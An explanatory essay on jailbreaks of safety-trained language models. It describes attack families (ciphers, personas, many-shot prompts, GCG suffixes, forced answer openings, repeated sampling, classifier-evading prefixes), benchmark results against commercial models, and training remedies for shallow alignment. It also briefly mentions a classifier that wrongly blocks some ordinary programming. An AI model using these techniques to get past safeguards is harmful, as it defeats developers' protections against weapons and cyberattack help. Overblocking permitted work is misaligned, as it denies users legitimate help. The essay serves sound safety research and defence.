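# Why aligned language models still fail under jailbreak prompts, and whether architectural constraints can help

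## Jailbreaks, safety training and the parts of a transformer

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies that offer them as chatbots train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The user may wrap the request in a story, put it into a cipher, append a string of odd characters found by a computer search, or ask many times.

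Current models refuse plainly worded harmful requests more reliably than earlier models did, but that improvement does not extend to jailbreaks, as Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found when they ran nine attacks against two small open models. Researchers disagree about why. Some blame the training, while others blame the network's design and want to constrain its layers to make certain failures impossible, or at least harder to cause. Judging that proposal requires some knowledge of what the layers do.

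### One request, from tokens to an answer

Nearly all current chatbots run on a transformer, a network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard account of its parts. When a user asks a chatbot how to build a pipe bomb, the software first cuts the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. That vector is the token's first hidden state. The lookup ignores context, so "bomb" starts with the same vector in "pipe bomb" as in "bath bomb".

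The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens. At every position, it computes positive weights over that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to one, and attention uses them to form a weighted sum of what it reads at those positions. After attention, the hidden state at "bomb" contains information about "pipe" or "bath", so it differs between the two cases.

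The feed-forward sublayer comes next and transforms each token's hidden state separately. It multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix of learned weights, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function $g$, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\text{FFN}(h) = g(h\,W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

Ferrando and colleagues report a common reading in which the columns of the first matrix detect patterns and the rows of the second hold what the sublayer adds to the hidden state when it finds one. For example, a detector for weapon-making might add "dangerous request", though real detectors are rarely that clear-cut. The weights in both matrices can be negative, so a later sublayer can subtract what an earlier one added, and the case for monotone layers starts from this fact.

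Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its result to what is already there, and engineers call this arrangement a residual connection. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

where the first $\Delta$ is the contribution of attention and the second that of the feed-forward sublayer. Before each part reads the hidden state, modern models also normalise it. In the classic version this means subtracting the mean of the entries and dividing by their spread, followed by a learned rescaling. Normalisation stabilises training by keeping the numbers in a workable range. It also ties the entries to one another: change one of them and, after normalisation, the others generally shift too.

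After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state of the final token and multiplies it by one more matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one. The network has no separate switch for refusing, so its response to the pipe-bomb question depends largely on whether most of the probability is on tokens that open a refusal or on tokens that open an answer.

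### Where refusal comes from

The probabilities come from training, which proceeds in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published every stage. First, in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text. After pretraining, the model has learned from a good deal of what people write, including harmful material, and has no particular tendency to refuse to continue such text. In instruction tuning, developers then fine-tune the model on requests paired with good answers. Preference training comes next and uses two answers to the same request, making the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Olmo 3's training ends with reinforcement learning, largely on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

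Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a pretrained model to refuse harmful requests. Developers often mix it into the instruction-tuning and preference-tuning stages. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), for example, the model answers each harmful prompt three times. If it produces both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the two become a training pair in which the refusal is preferred. Training makes many small changes to the weights, rather than adding explicit rules, until refusals become likely on prompts like those in the training set.

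That training set is small compared with the rest of training. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took roughly 56 days to train, about 47 for pretraining and its extensions and about 9 for all the later stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe for those later stages, with 2.1 million instruction examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in the mix, supplies 10,957 of the examples (about 0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs (about 1.5%). These shares make it plausible that pretraining contains far more ways of phrasing a harmful request than safety training does. They do not prove that refusal is fragile, because a model can learn a great deal from a small dataset.

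### What counts as a jailbreak

The US standards agency NIST has tried to standardize the terms. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user tries to get around restrictions on the model's output through prompts.

Unlike a jailbreak, a prompt injection is written by someone other than the user, and the user is usually the victim. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model reads them while working for the user and follows them against the user's wishes. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through a single channel, as one sequence of tokens. Writers use the term inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues call the hidden kind "indirect" prompt injection and also apply the broader term to users who override a developer's instructions,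 while the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. An attack can be both, but Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy, which excludes an injection that merely diverts an assistant from one permitted task to another.

Fine-tuning a model to remove its safety training differs from jailbreaking, which changes only the text that goes into the model. A person who has the model's weights, or who can use a developer's fine-tuning service, may retrain the model until it stops refusing.

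### What jailbreaks exploit

Many of the oldest jailbreaks rely on framing. The prompt gives the model a persona that ignores rules, places the request in a story within a story, or forbids the phrases models usually use to refuse. Safety training and instruction tuning then conflict, because the model has learned both to do what users ask and to refuse harmful requests. The research literature calls this "competing objectives".

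Jailbreaks that use encodings or rare languages exploit gaps in safety training. Pretraining gives a model some command of simple ciphers, ASCII art and languages in which its developers collected little safety data. The model can therefore understand a request in one of these forms without having learned to refuse it. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, argue that some such gap is unavoidable, because no preference dataset can cover everything that pretraining did. According to *Snare* (2026), though, these attacks quickly become less effective once developers update their safety mechanisms.

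Other attacks take place over several messages. The first ones look harmless, each later one asks for slightly more, and the model's refusals gradually weaken. *Snare* rates these attacks as slow and inconsistent across sessions and models. Many-shot jailbreaking gets a related effect from a single long prompt, which the attacker fills with examples of an assistant complying. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) notes in its overview that this attack becomes more successful as the number of examples grows.

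To create an optimised string, the attacker chooses a goal, typically that the answer should begin with an agreeable phrase, and an algorithm searches for tokens that make this opening likely when added after the harmful request. The string often reads as gibberish, though newer methods can produce fluent text.

Repeated sampling can jailbreak a model without a cleverly written prompt. The software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. If a model refuses 99 times in 100 and the attempts are independent, the probability that it answers at least once in 100 attempts is about 63%. Peláez-González and colleagues also describe jailbreaks that only change how many candidate tokens the software chooses from.

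Attackers combine these methods freely. The methods also remain the standard test for new defences. *TERM* (2026), for example, covers personas, optimised suffixes, encodings, other languages and nested scenarios in its experiments.

### Gradients and the attacker's access

The search for an optimised string usually relies on gradients. A gradient gives, for each number that goes into a calculation, how fast the result would change if that number changed slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust a model's weights during training, while the text stays fixed. An attacker leaves the weights alone and uses gradients to look for changes to the text that would make the desired opening more probable.

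Text comes in whole tokens, so an attacker can't adjust it by tiny amounts. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient only as a guide to promising token swaps. It tests a selection of them on the model, keeps the one that works best and repeats.

A white-box attack uses the model's weights, or gradients computed from them. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read replies, so they can't compute the target's gradients, but they can still search for prompts that work. In one common set-up, a second language model proposes prompts and a third judges the replies, and the loop runs until a prompt succeeds. A black-box attacker can also optimise a string using the gradients of a model whose weights are public, then try it on a closed model. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such transfers let attackers use open models to reach closed systems.

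An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as knowledge of the model's weights. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to get round it. Vassilev and colleagues class adaptive attacks as white-box, but an attacker can know how a filter works without seeing the weights of the model behind it.

### Two kinds of brittleness

People who write about jailbreaks often call models brittle, meaning that a trained behaviour fails when the input changes in ways that should not matter. The word covers two different failures.

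One problem is that replacing a few tokens can change a model's output even when the meaning stays the same. Willison reports a case in which researchers took attack text written in the style that a model expects from a particular speaker in the conversation and reworded it slightly. The attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, though the two versions mean the same thing to a human reader.

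The other kind of failure occurs when a request changes form. A user puts the request into a cipher or a little-used language, so that almost every token differs from the plain version, and the model no longer refuses it, although its meaning is the same.

Peláez-González and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of jailbreak by cause. One occurs where safety examples are too sparse in some region of language, and the other where there are none. Other work doesn't separate them as clearly. In a chapter mostly about tiny perturbations, Vassilev and colleagues discuss a jailbreak that spells a forbidden word in keyboard art, and remark that the "semantic distance between the two prompts is precisely zero". The two prompts do have the same meaning, but their tokens are very different, so the change is not a tiny perturbation. Role-play fits neither kind well because a persona adds content to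 the prompt, but it is closer to a change of form than to a stray token.

This difference matters a great deal for architectural proposals. A mathematical limit on how strongly a network reacts to small changes in its input is directly relevant to the first failure. It is likely to help much less with a request in cipher, because the hidden states of that request start out far from those of the plain version.

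### Four proposed remedies

The first proposal is to change how the network is trained while keeping its design. On this view, safety training is too shallow, and better data and objectives would make the model refuse harmful requests in more situations and at later points in an answer.

*Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (Cooper, Nadali and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of training fixes weaknesses only after someone has found them. It proposes making the feed-forward sublayers monotone, which roughly means that a stronger input can never produce a weaker output, while leaving attention unconstrained.

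Some other architectural proposals would limit how much a network can amplify a small difference as it passes from layer to layer. Others would represent instructions and data separately inside the model, so that it could not treat a sentence from a web page as an instruction.

The remaining view is that any model will sometimes fail, so protection should come from outside it, through classifiers that screen prompts and answers and systems that limit what a compromised model can do. Vassilev and colleagues describe both measures, but caution that the classifiers can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard.

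## How often jailbreaks still succeed

All four proposals address a problem that became widely known in 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues published the GCG search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They optimised a single suffix against many harmful requests and more than one open model at once. The suffix also worked on requests that weren't used in the search, and on closed chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen. Attackers no longer needed to be good at writing prompts, because a computer could generate any number of these suffixes.

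Three years later, whether a jailbreak succeeds depends heavily on which company made the model and how much effort the attacker makes. Some leading models can still be jailbroken with old tricks reused from public forums. Others resist all of those tricks, but researchers have used attacks that search for a weakness to get past the safeguards of slightly older models from the same companies.

### Four commercial models under the same attacks

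The broadest recent comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) from FAR.AI, a research non-profit that also tests unreleased models for developers. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as recipes that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

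They started from 67 building blocks, most of which they adapted from papers, code repositories and online communities. Of the 67, 23 carry the harmful request, for instance by hiding it in a made-up technical handbook with a gap for the model to fill. The rest add something, such as a persona, invented examples of earlier compliance, an encoding or a scripted follow-up question. The blocks combine in more than 100 million ways. The team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker had put together by hand. They tested each combination on eight requests per domain, then 24, then all 72, and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half in either of the first two rounds.

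| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok fell to $24, according to FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok in at least one domain. The expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already found, since both methods ranked the domains of the two weaker models in nearly the same order.

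The $14,000 figure is a lower bound, and nobody knows whether spending that much, or any amount, would produce a jailbreak. Finding nothing in 1,000 tries doesn't rule out a small number of successes elsewhere. If three in every thousand combinations were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. All the dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

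The test conditions were nearly the same for all four models, though the launch statement calls them identical. Gemini was tested about two weeks before the other three and had a lower limit on answer length, which cut off fewer than 0.1% of its answers. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did less reasoning in the first round than the two weaker models. Timm and colleagues report that more reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference put the two more resistant models at a disadvantage. These differences don't come close to explaining a gap of more than a hundredfold.

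Newer versions are not reliably safer. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons against Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 did no better than its predecessor in the other four domains, and did worse in some. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strong models, had already resisted all of the expert's combinations.

The most important limit on these results is that every attack was static. The team left out methods that adjust to the target's replies, including GCG, because running them against every model and request would have taken too much compute. They note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust targets.

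### What a determined attacker can do

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has spent years working on jailbreaks with most of the leading developers. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the institute had broken every system it had tested, but that the effort required had risen a great deal. For some models, it rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and models with public weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed systems.

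Davies defines a universal jailbreak as a method that gives consistent, accurate help across the many exchanges a harmful project needs, which is harder to achieve than one toxic reply. He also found that general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between models in resistance to jailbreaks. He interprets this to mean that the gains came from engineering work on safeguards, and that smarter models are not automatically safer. The models in those tests have since had successors, so the hours describe late 2025.

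Davies and others later developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a black-box attack that builds a prefix step by step until the safeguard classifiers around the model stop blocking the request. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested it on the company's own classifiers. One run of the search produced 135 prefixes. The researchers then gave 25 harmful biology prompts to each of three protected models, and between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier.

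That percentage measures how often attacks evaded the classifier, which is not quite the same as how often they succeeded. If the model refused a request, the classifier would presumably let the refusal through, and the exchange would still count as an evasion.

This result is consistent with the zero success rates FAR.AI reported. Zhu and colleagues attacked older models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a search that adapts to its target, while FAR.AI attacked newer ones with fixed prompts. Neither team tested an adaptive search against Fable 5's safeguards.

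### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 did face restrictions over a jailbreak, though a much smaller one. On 12 June 2026, three days after its release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak.

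Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the government lifted the controls on 30 June, gives a fuller account. It traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming.

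Both accounts come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in presenting the matter as small. They do show that the company understood the suspension to concern a jailbreak. They also distinguish three kinds of jailbreak. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and calls a jailbreak minor if it only unlocks requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class. The company reported no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 after thousands of hours of testing by its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and private firms, but it expects that someone will eventually find one.

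### Whether a jailbroken answer is any good

An attack can get past every safeguard and still produce a useless answer. A model that has to read a cipher, stay in character and reply in code has less capacity left to answer a chemistry question well. Earlier researchers called this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. It gave defenders some reassurance, because stronger safeguards push attackers towards more complicated prompts.

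Zhu and colleagues measured the jailbreak tax on five Claude models. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced attackers who had worked against real safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers, and the other nine used methods such as role-play and optimised suffixes. Answers about weapons are hard to grade, so the researchers used five multiple-choice tests of biology and scientific reasoning instead. They wrapped each question in each jailbreak, tried ten ways of asking for the answer, and kept the best score, as a patient attacker would.

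When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7% and still outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on every test. Much of the difference came from ciphers, because Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. Safety training therefore has to cover more disguised requests in a more capable model.

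Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. Its prefix targets the classifier and leaves the question in plain language, so the model can ignore the prefix and answer. Some elaborate ciphers also evaded the classifiers fairly often, but they reduced the model's performance by about a third.

Jailbreaks still reduce performance on some tasks, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. Across all the models, jailbroken models lost 12.0% of their normal score on a test that mostly requires recall of biology, and 21.8% on one that requires long reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% when jailbroken. Guessing raises multiple-choice scores, so the measured losses may be too small. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on the tax when they argue that a model is safe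 to release. That seems right for factual questions, but the evidence is much thinner for long projects.

### What repeated attempts add

The arithmetic of repeated sampling is simple as long as every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is then

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 1,000. A model that refuses 199 times out of 200 is therefore not safe against a person who uses a script to repeat attempts, unless the provider notices and cuts them off.

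Real curves look different because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half the requests in a test set get a harmful answer on 1% of attempts and the other half never do. The average is still 0.5%, but after 1,000 attempts on each request the attacker has broken about 50% of them, whereas the formula predicts 99.3%. The attacker breaks the easy requests early and mostly wastes further attempts on the rest.

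At Harvard's Kempner Institute, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, worked out what this implies for large numbers of attempts. Let $P$ be the probability that a given request gets a safe answer on one attempt, and $\Pi_k$ the share of requests broken within $k$ attempts. The share that survives, $1-\Pi_k$, is the average of $P^k$ over all requests. When $k$ is large, only requests with $P$ close to its maximum contribute to that average. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, the surviving share shrinks slowly, as a power of $k$:

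$$1-\Pi_k \approx C\,k^{-\nu}$$

Here every tenfold increase in attempts divides the survivors by the same factor. If even the safest request has some fixed chance of a harmful answer, an exponential term joins in and soon wipes out the survivors:

$$1-\Pi_k \approx C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

In experiments on Llama and OLMo models, harmful requests on their own gave the slow curve. Adding an optimised string could produce the fast curve, as it did for a small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A stronger GPT model stayed on the slow curve even under attack. So on a weak model, an optimised string may both raise the average success rate and leave no request nearly safe.

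Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both curves. Biroli, a researcher at the University of Chicago, borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which a particle sits in a trap until a random thermal kick carries it over the barrier. The attacker makes $N$ slightly altered versions of a request and samples $M$ answers to each. The probability that one answer to version $a$ of request $b$ is harmful is

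$$p_{b,a} = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\alpha_b-\eta_{b,a}/T}\right)$$

The barrier $\alpha_b$ depends on the request and stays the same however the attacker alters the prompt. The second barrier, $\eta_{b,a}$, varies randomly between altered versions, so some alterations make it low by chance. The temperature $T$ sets how randomly the model picks tokens, and raising it weakens only the second barrier. Five numbers then describe a language model: the average and spread of the first barrier across requests, the average and spread of its susceptibility to alterations, and the correlation between the barrier and the susceptibility.

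On this account, the overall barrier varies across requests roughly along a bell curve, so the exponent $\nu$ keeps rising as the attacker tries more versions, rather than staying fixed as in a power law. Biroli measured it at about 0.1 for two versions and above 2 for several hundred. Fitted on the first 100 versions, the five numbers predicted the surviving share out to 10,000 versions with a typical error of a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for an earlier formula.

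Biroli also attributes the exponential stage to the size of the test set. With 400 requests, the attack eventually breaks all but the hardest one, and from then on the curve is that request's curve, which is exponential. This explains Biroli's data well but may not explain the Kempner result. Biroli mostly added random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt and excludes searches such as GCG from the theory, while Halder and colleagues saw exponential growth when they used strings from such searches. Biroli's models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, so neither the five numbers nor the exponents can be applied to the largest commercial systems without new tests.

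Biroli attacked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after fine-tuning, which left its architecture unchanged. Before fine-tuning, the typical altered request got a harmful answer about half the time. Afterwards, the average $\alpha_b$ was nearly four times as high. Biroli infers that the barrier comes from training rather than the architecture, which is fair for this pair of models. But Biroli's experiment can't show whether a different architecture would help training build a higher or more even barrier.

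### Why the counts mislead

Hundreds of thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so researchers use another language model to flag the harmful ones. Biroli ran two such models on the same answers. One flagged 4.4% and the other 0.3%. People who checked a sample without knowing the models' verdicts agreed with 14% of the first model's flags and 79% of the second's.

Repeated sampling makes such errors much worse. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 200, and its errors are independent, it will report a jailbreak for 99.3% of requests after 1,000 attempts each, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. A published curve that climbs towards 100% may therefore reflect the judge's errors as much as the model's failures, unless people have checked the successes.

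FAR.AI's automated graders erred in the opposite direction. Three graders had to agree that an answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful content on a checklist. Timm and colleagues compared their verdicts with human labels on 600 answers and found that the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. The human labellers were experienced attackers without training in the weapons domains, and they did not check whether the answers were correct.

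Jailbreak tests also differ in whether they attack a whole service or only the network. FAR.AI reached all its targets through the companies' own interfaces, where providers usually run filters around the model, so the zero for Fable 5 is a result for the whole service and should not be credited to the network alone. The Kempner and Chicago experiments tested open models without such filters. An architectural constraint changes only the network, so its effect shows up most clearly in tests on unfiltered models, and a commercial product's record is a poor baseline for it.

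### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Because people define success in so many ways, researchers and companies disagree about how to interpret a given finding. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, and that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to submit them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which makes such reports.

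The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it, assessors give each jailbreak a score from zero to three on four points:

- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
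- capability scope: how many unrelated kinds of attack it helps with;
- ease of deployment: how little skill and supervision it needs;
- ease of discovery: how easily someone could find it or look it up.

The first two scores determine severity, the last two determine likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits the effect of the other scores. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

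The draft closely resembles one that Anthropic published after the Fable 5 suspension. Anthropic's version illustrates how the baseline moves with a hypothetical jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have rated as severe in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Today it scores zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A company can use such a scale to decide which reports to deal with first. The scale is of little use for comparing how robust two networks are, because a jailbreak's rating can fall to zero while the model remains exactly as easy to break.

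## The view that safety training is too shallow

The most common explanation for jailbreaks is that they result from flaws in how developers train their models, not from the transformer architecture. If so, the same network with better training should resist attacks that now succeed. Several research teams have tested this by retraining a model, or changing its internal computations, without altering its architecture.

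### Two ways in which safety training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the standard version of this explanation in *Jailbroken*. They traced jailbreaks to two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and used each to construct new attacks.

Training a model to refuse can conflict with what it learned in pretraining, as well as with its training to follow instructions. In one simple attack, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase and then answer a harmful request. The model writes the phrase because it is harmless, and training penalises refusals of harmless instructions. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in pretraining text, so the model is then more likely to answer than to refuse.

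To check this account, Wei and colleagues changed only the phrase. The original attack worked on GPT-4 for 22% of 32 harmful requests, but for only 6% when the phrase was a plain greeting. A second attack, which banned words that refusals normally contain, worked for 25% of the requests. When they reversed the rules and encouraged apologies, it worked for none. The 22% and 6% figures represent only seven and two successes, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

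Mismatched generalisation is their term for the gap between abilities and safety training that ciphers and rare languages exploit. GPT-4 could read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, but had probably not been trained to refuse requests written in it. It gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests when both the request and the answer were in Base64, and to 9% when only the request was. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer here because it was less capable. It gave harmful answers to just 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, largely because it couldn't follow Base64 instructions.

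The full experiment covered 30 prompting methods, and the researchers labelled every answer by hand. The strongest method combined several simple attacks. It worked on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. On 317 further requests that were not used to design the method, the rates were 93% for GPT-4 and 87% for Claude. If an attacker could pick the best of 28 attacks for each request, all 32 requests succeeded against every model. A success meant an on-topic answer, whether or not it was accurate.

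All three models are long obsolete, and the two most resistant models in FAR.AI's tests withstood every combination of public tricks like these. But Wei and colleagues also made an argument that doesn't depend on particular models. A common method of safety training penalises a model for moving too far from its pretrained predictions, so it always trades refusals against the habits of pretraining. A larger model has the same trade-off, along with new abilities that safety training has to cover. The researchers suggested that developers might have to teach values during pretraining instead of adding them afterwards.

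### The first few tokens

Competing objectives explain why an agreeable opening helps an attacker, but not why a model that has written five harmless words is so unlikely to then refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proposed that safety training mostly changes how an answer starts.

They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer from a jailbroken model, and compared a safety-trained chat model with the pretrained model behind it. At each position $k$ in the answer, they measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

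$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and $\pi$ is a model's probability for each possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. In the versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after them. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the model without safety training would have.

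Qi and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment on the pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training. The model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had learned in pretraining that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

Training can therefore take a shortcut. The probability of a complete harmful answer $y$ is a product:

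$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y_1\mid x)\times\pi(y_{>1}\mid x,y_1)$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Training can therefore bring it close to zero by making only the first token very unlikely, even if the rest of the answer remains almost certain once that token appears. Ordinary safety training does little to discourage this shortcut. People who write example answers don't begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, so once these reliably start with a refusal, training rarely includes a harmful opening from which the model could learn to recover.

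An attacker can exploit the shortcut by writing the opening of the answer for the model. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can do this, and some companies have offered it as a feature. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2's chat model continued harmfully on 42.1% of the requests, and forty tokens raised this to 57.0%. GCG strings exploit the same weakness through the prompt, and repeated sampling sometimes produces an agreeable opening by chance.

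### Teaching a model to recover

If the explanation is right, a model should become more robust when it learns to refuse in the middle of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. Training reduced the quantity

$$-\log \pi_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x,\,y_{\le k})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Half the time $k$ was zero, which is ordinary safety training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. A second part of the objective kept the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

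The table gives the share of test requests that produced a harmful answer from Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, as judged by GPT-4. Two of the attacks have two rows each because the researchers ran them on two sets of requests.

| Attack | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG string, first set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
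| GCG string, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The retraining made the model only slightly less useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The retraining didn't change the model's architecture, so the results are good evidence that the training was to blame. But GCG still worked on nearly one request in five, and an attacker who knew about the retraining could search for a string that makes a much longer harmful passage likely.

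Fine-tuning attacks also support the view that safety training is too shallow. Six small updates on 100 harmful examples raised a model's share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the updates changed the first few tokens of its answers most. When Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens, a full fine-tuning run on such examples ended with 4.6% harmful answers, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

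Other training methods can also extend refusal further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Average suppression between token positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with staged training. The staged models also resisted forced openings better.

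### Forced openings of any length

If a model is trained on openings of up to 100 tokens, an attacker can use one of 500. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested openings of up to 2,500 tokens, taken from the answers of a model they had deliberately trained to comply. They counted a refusal if a typical refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens.

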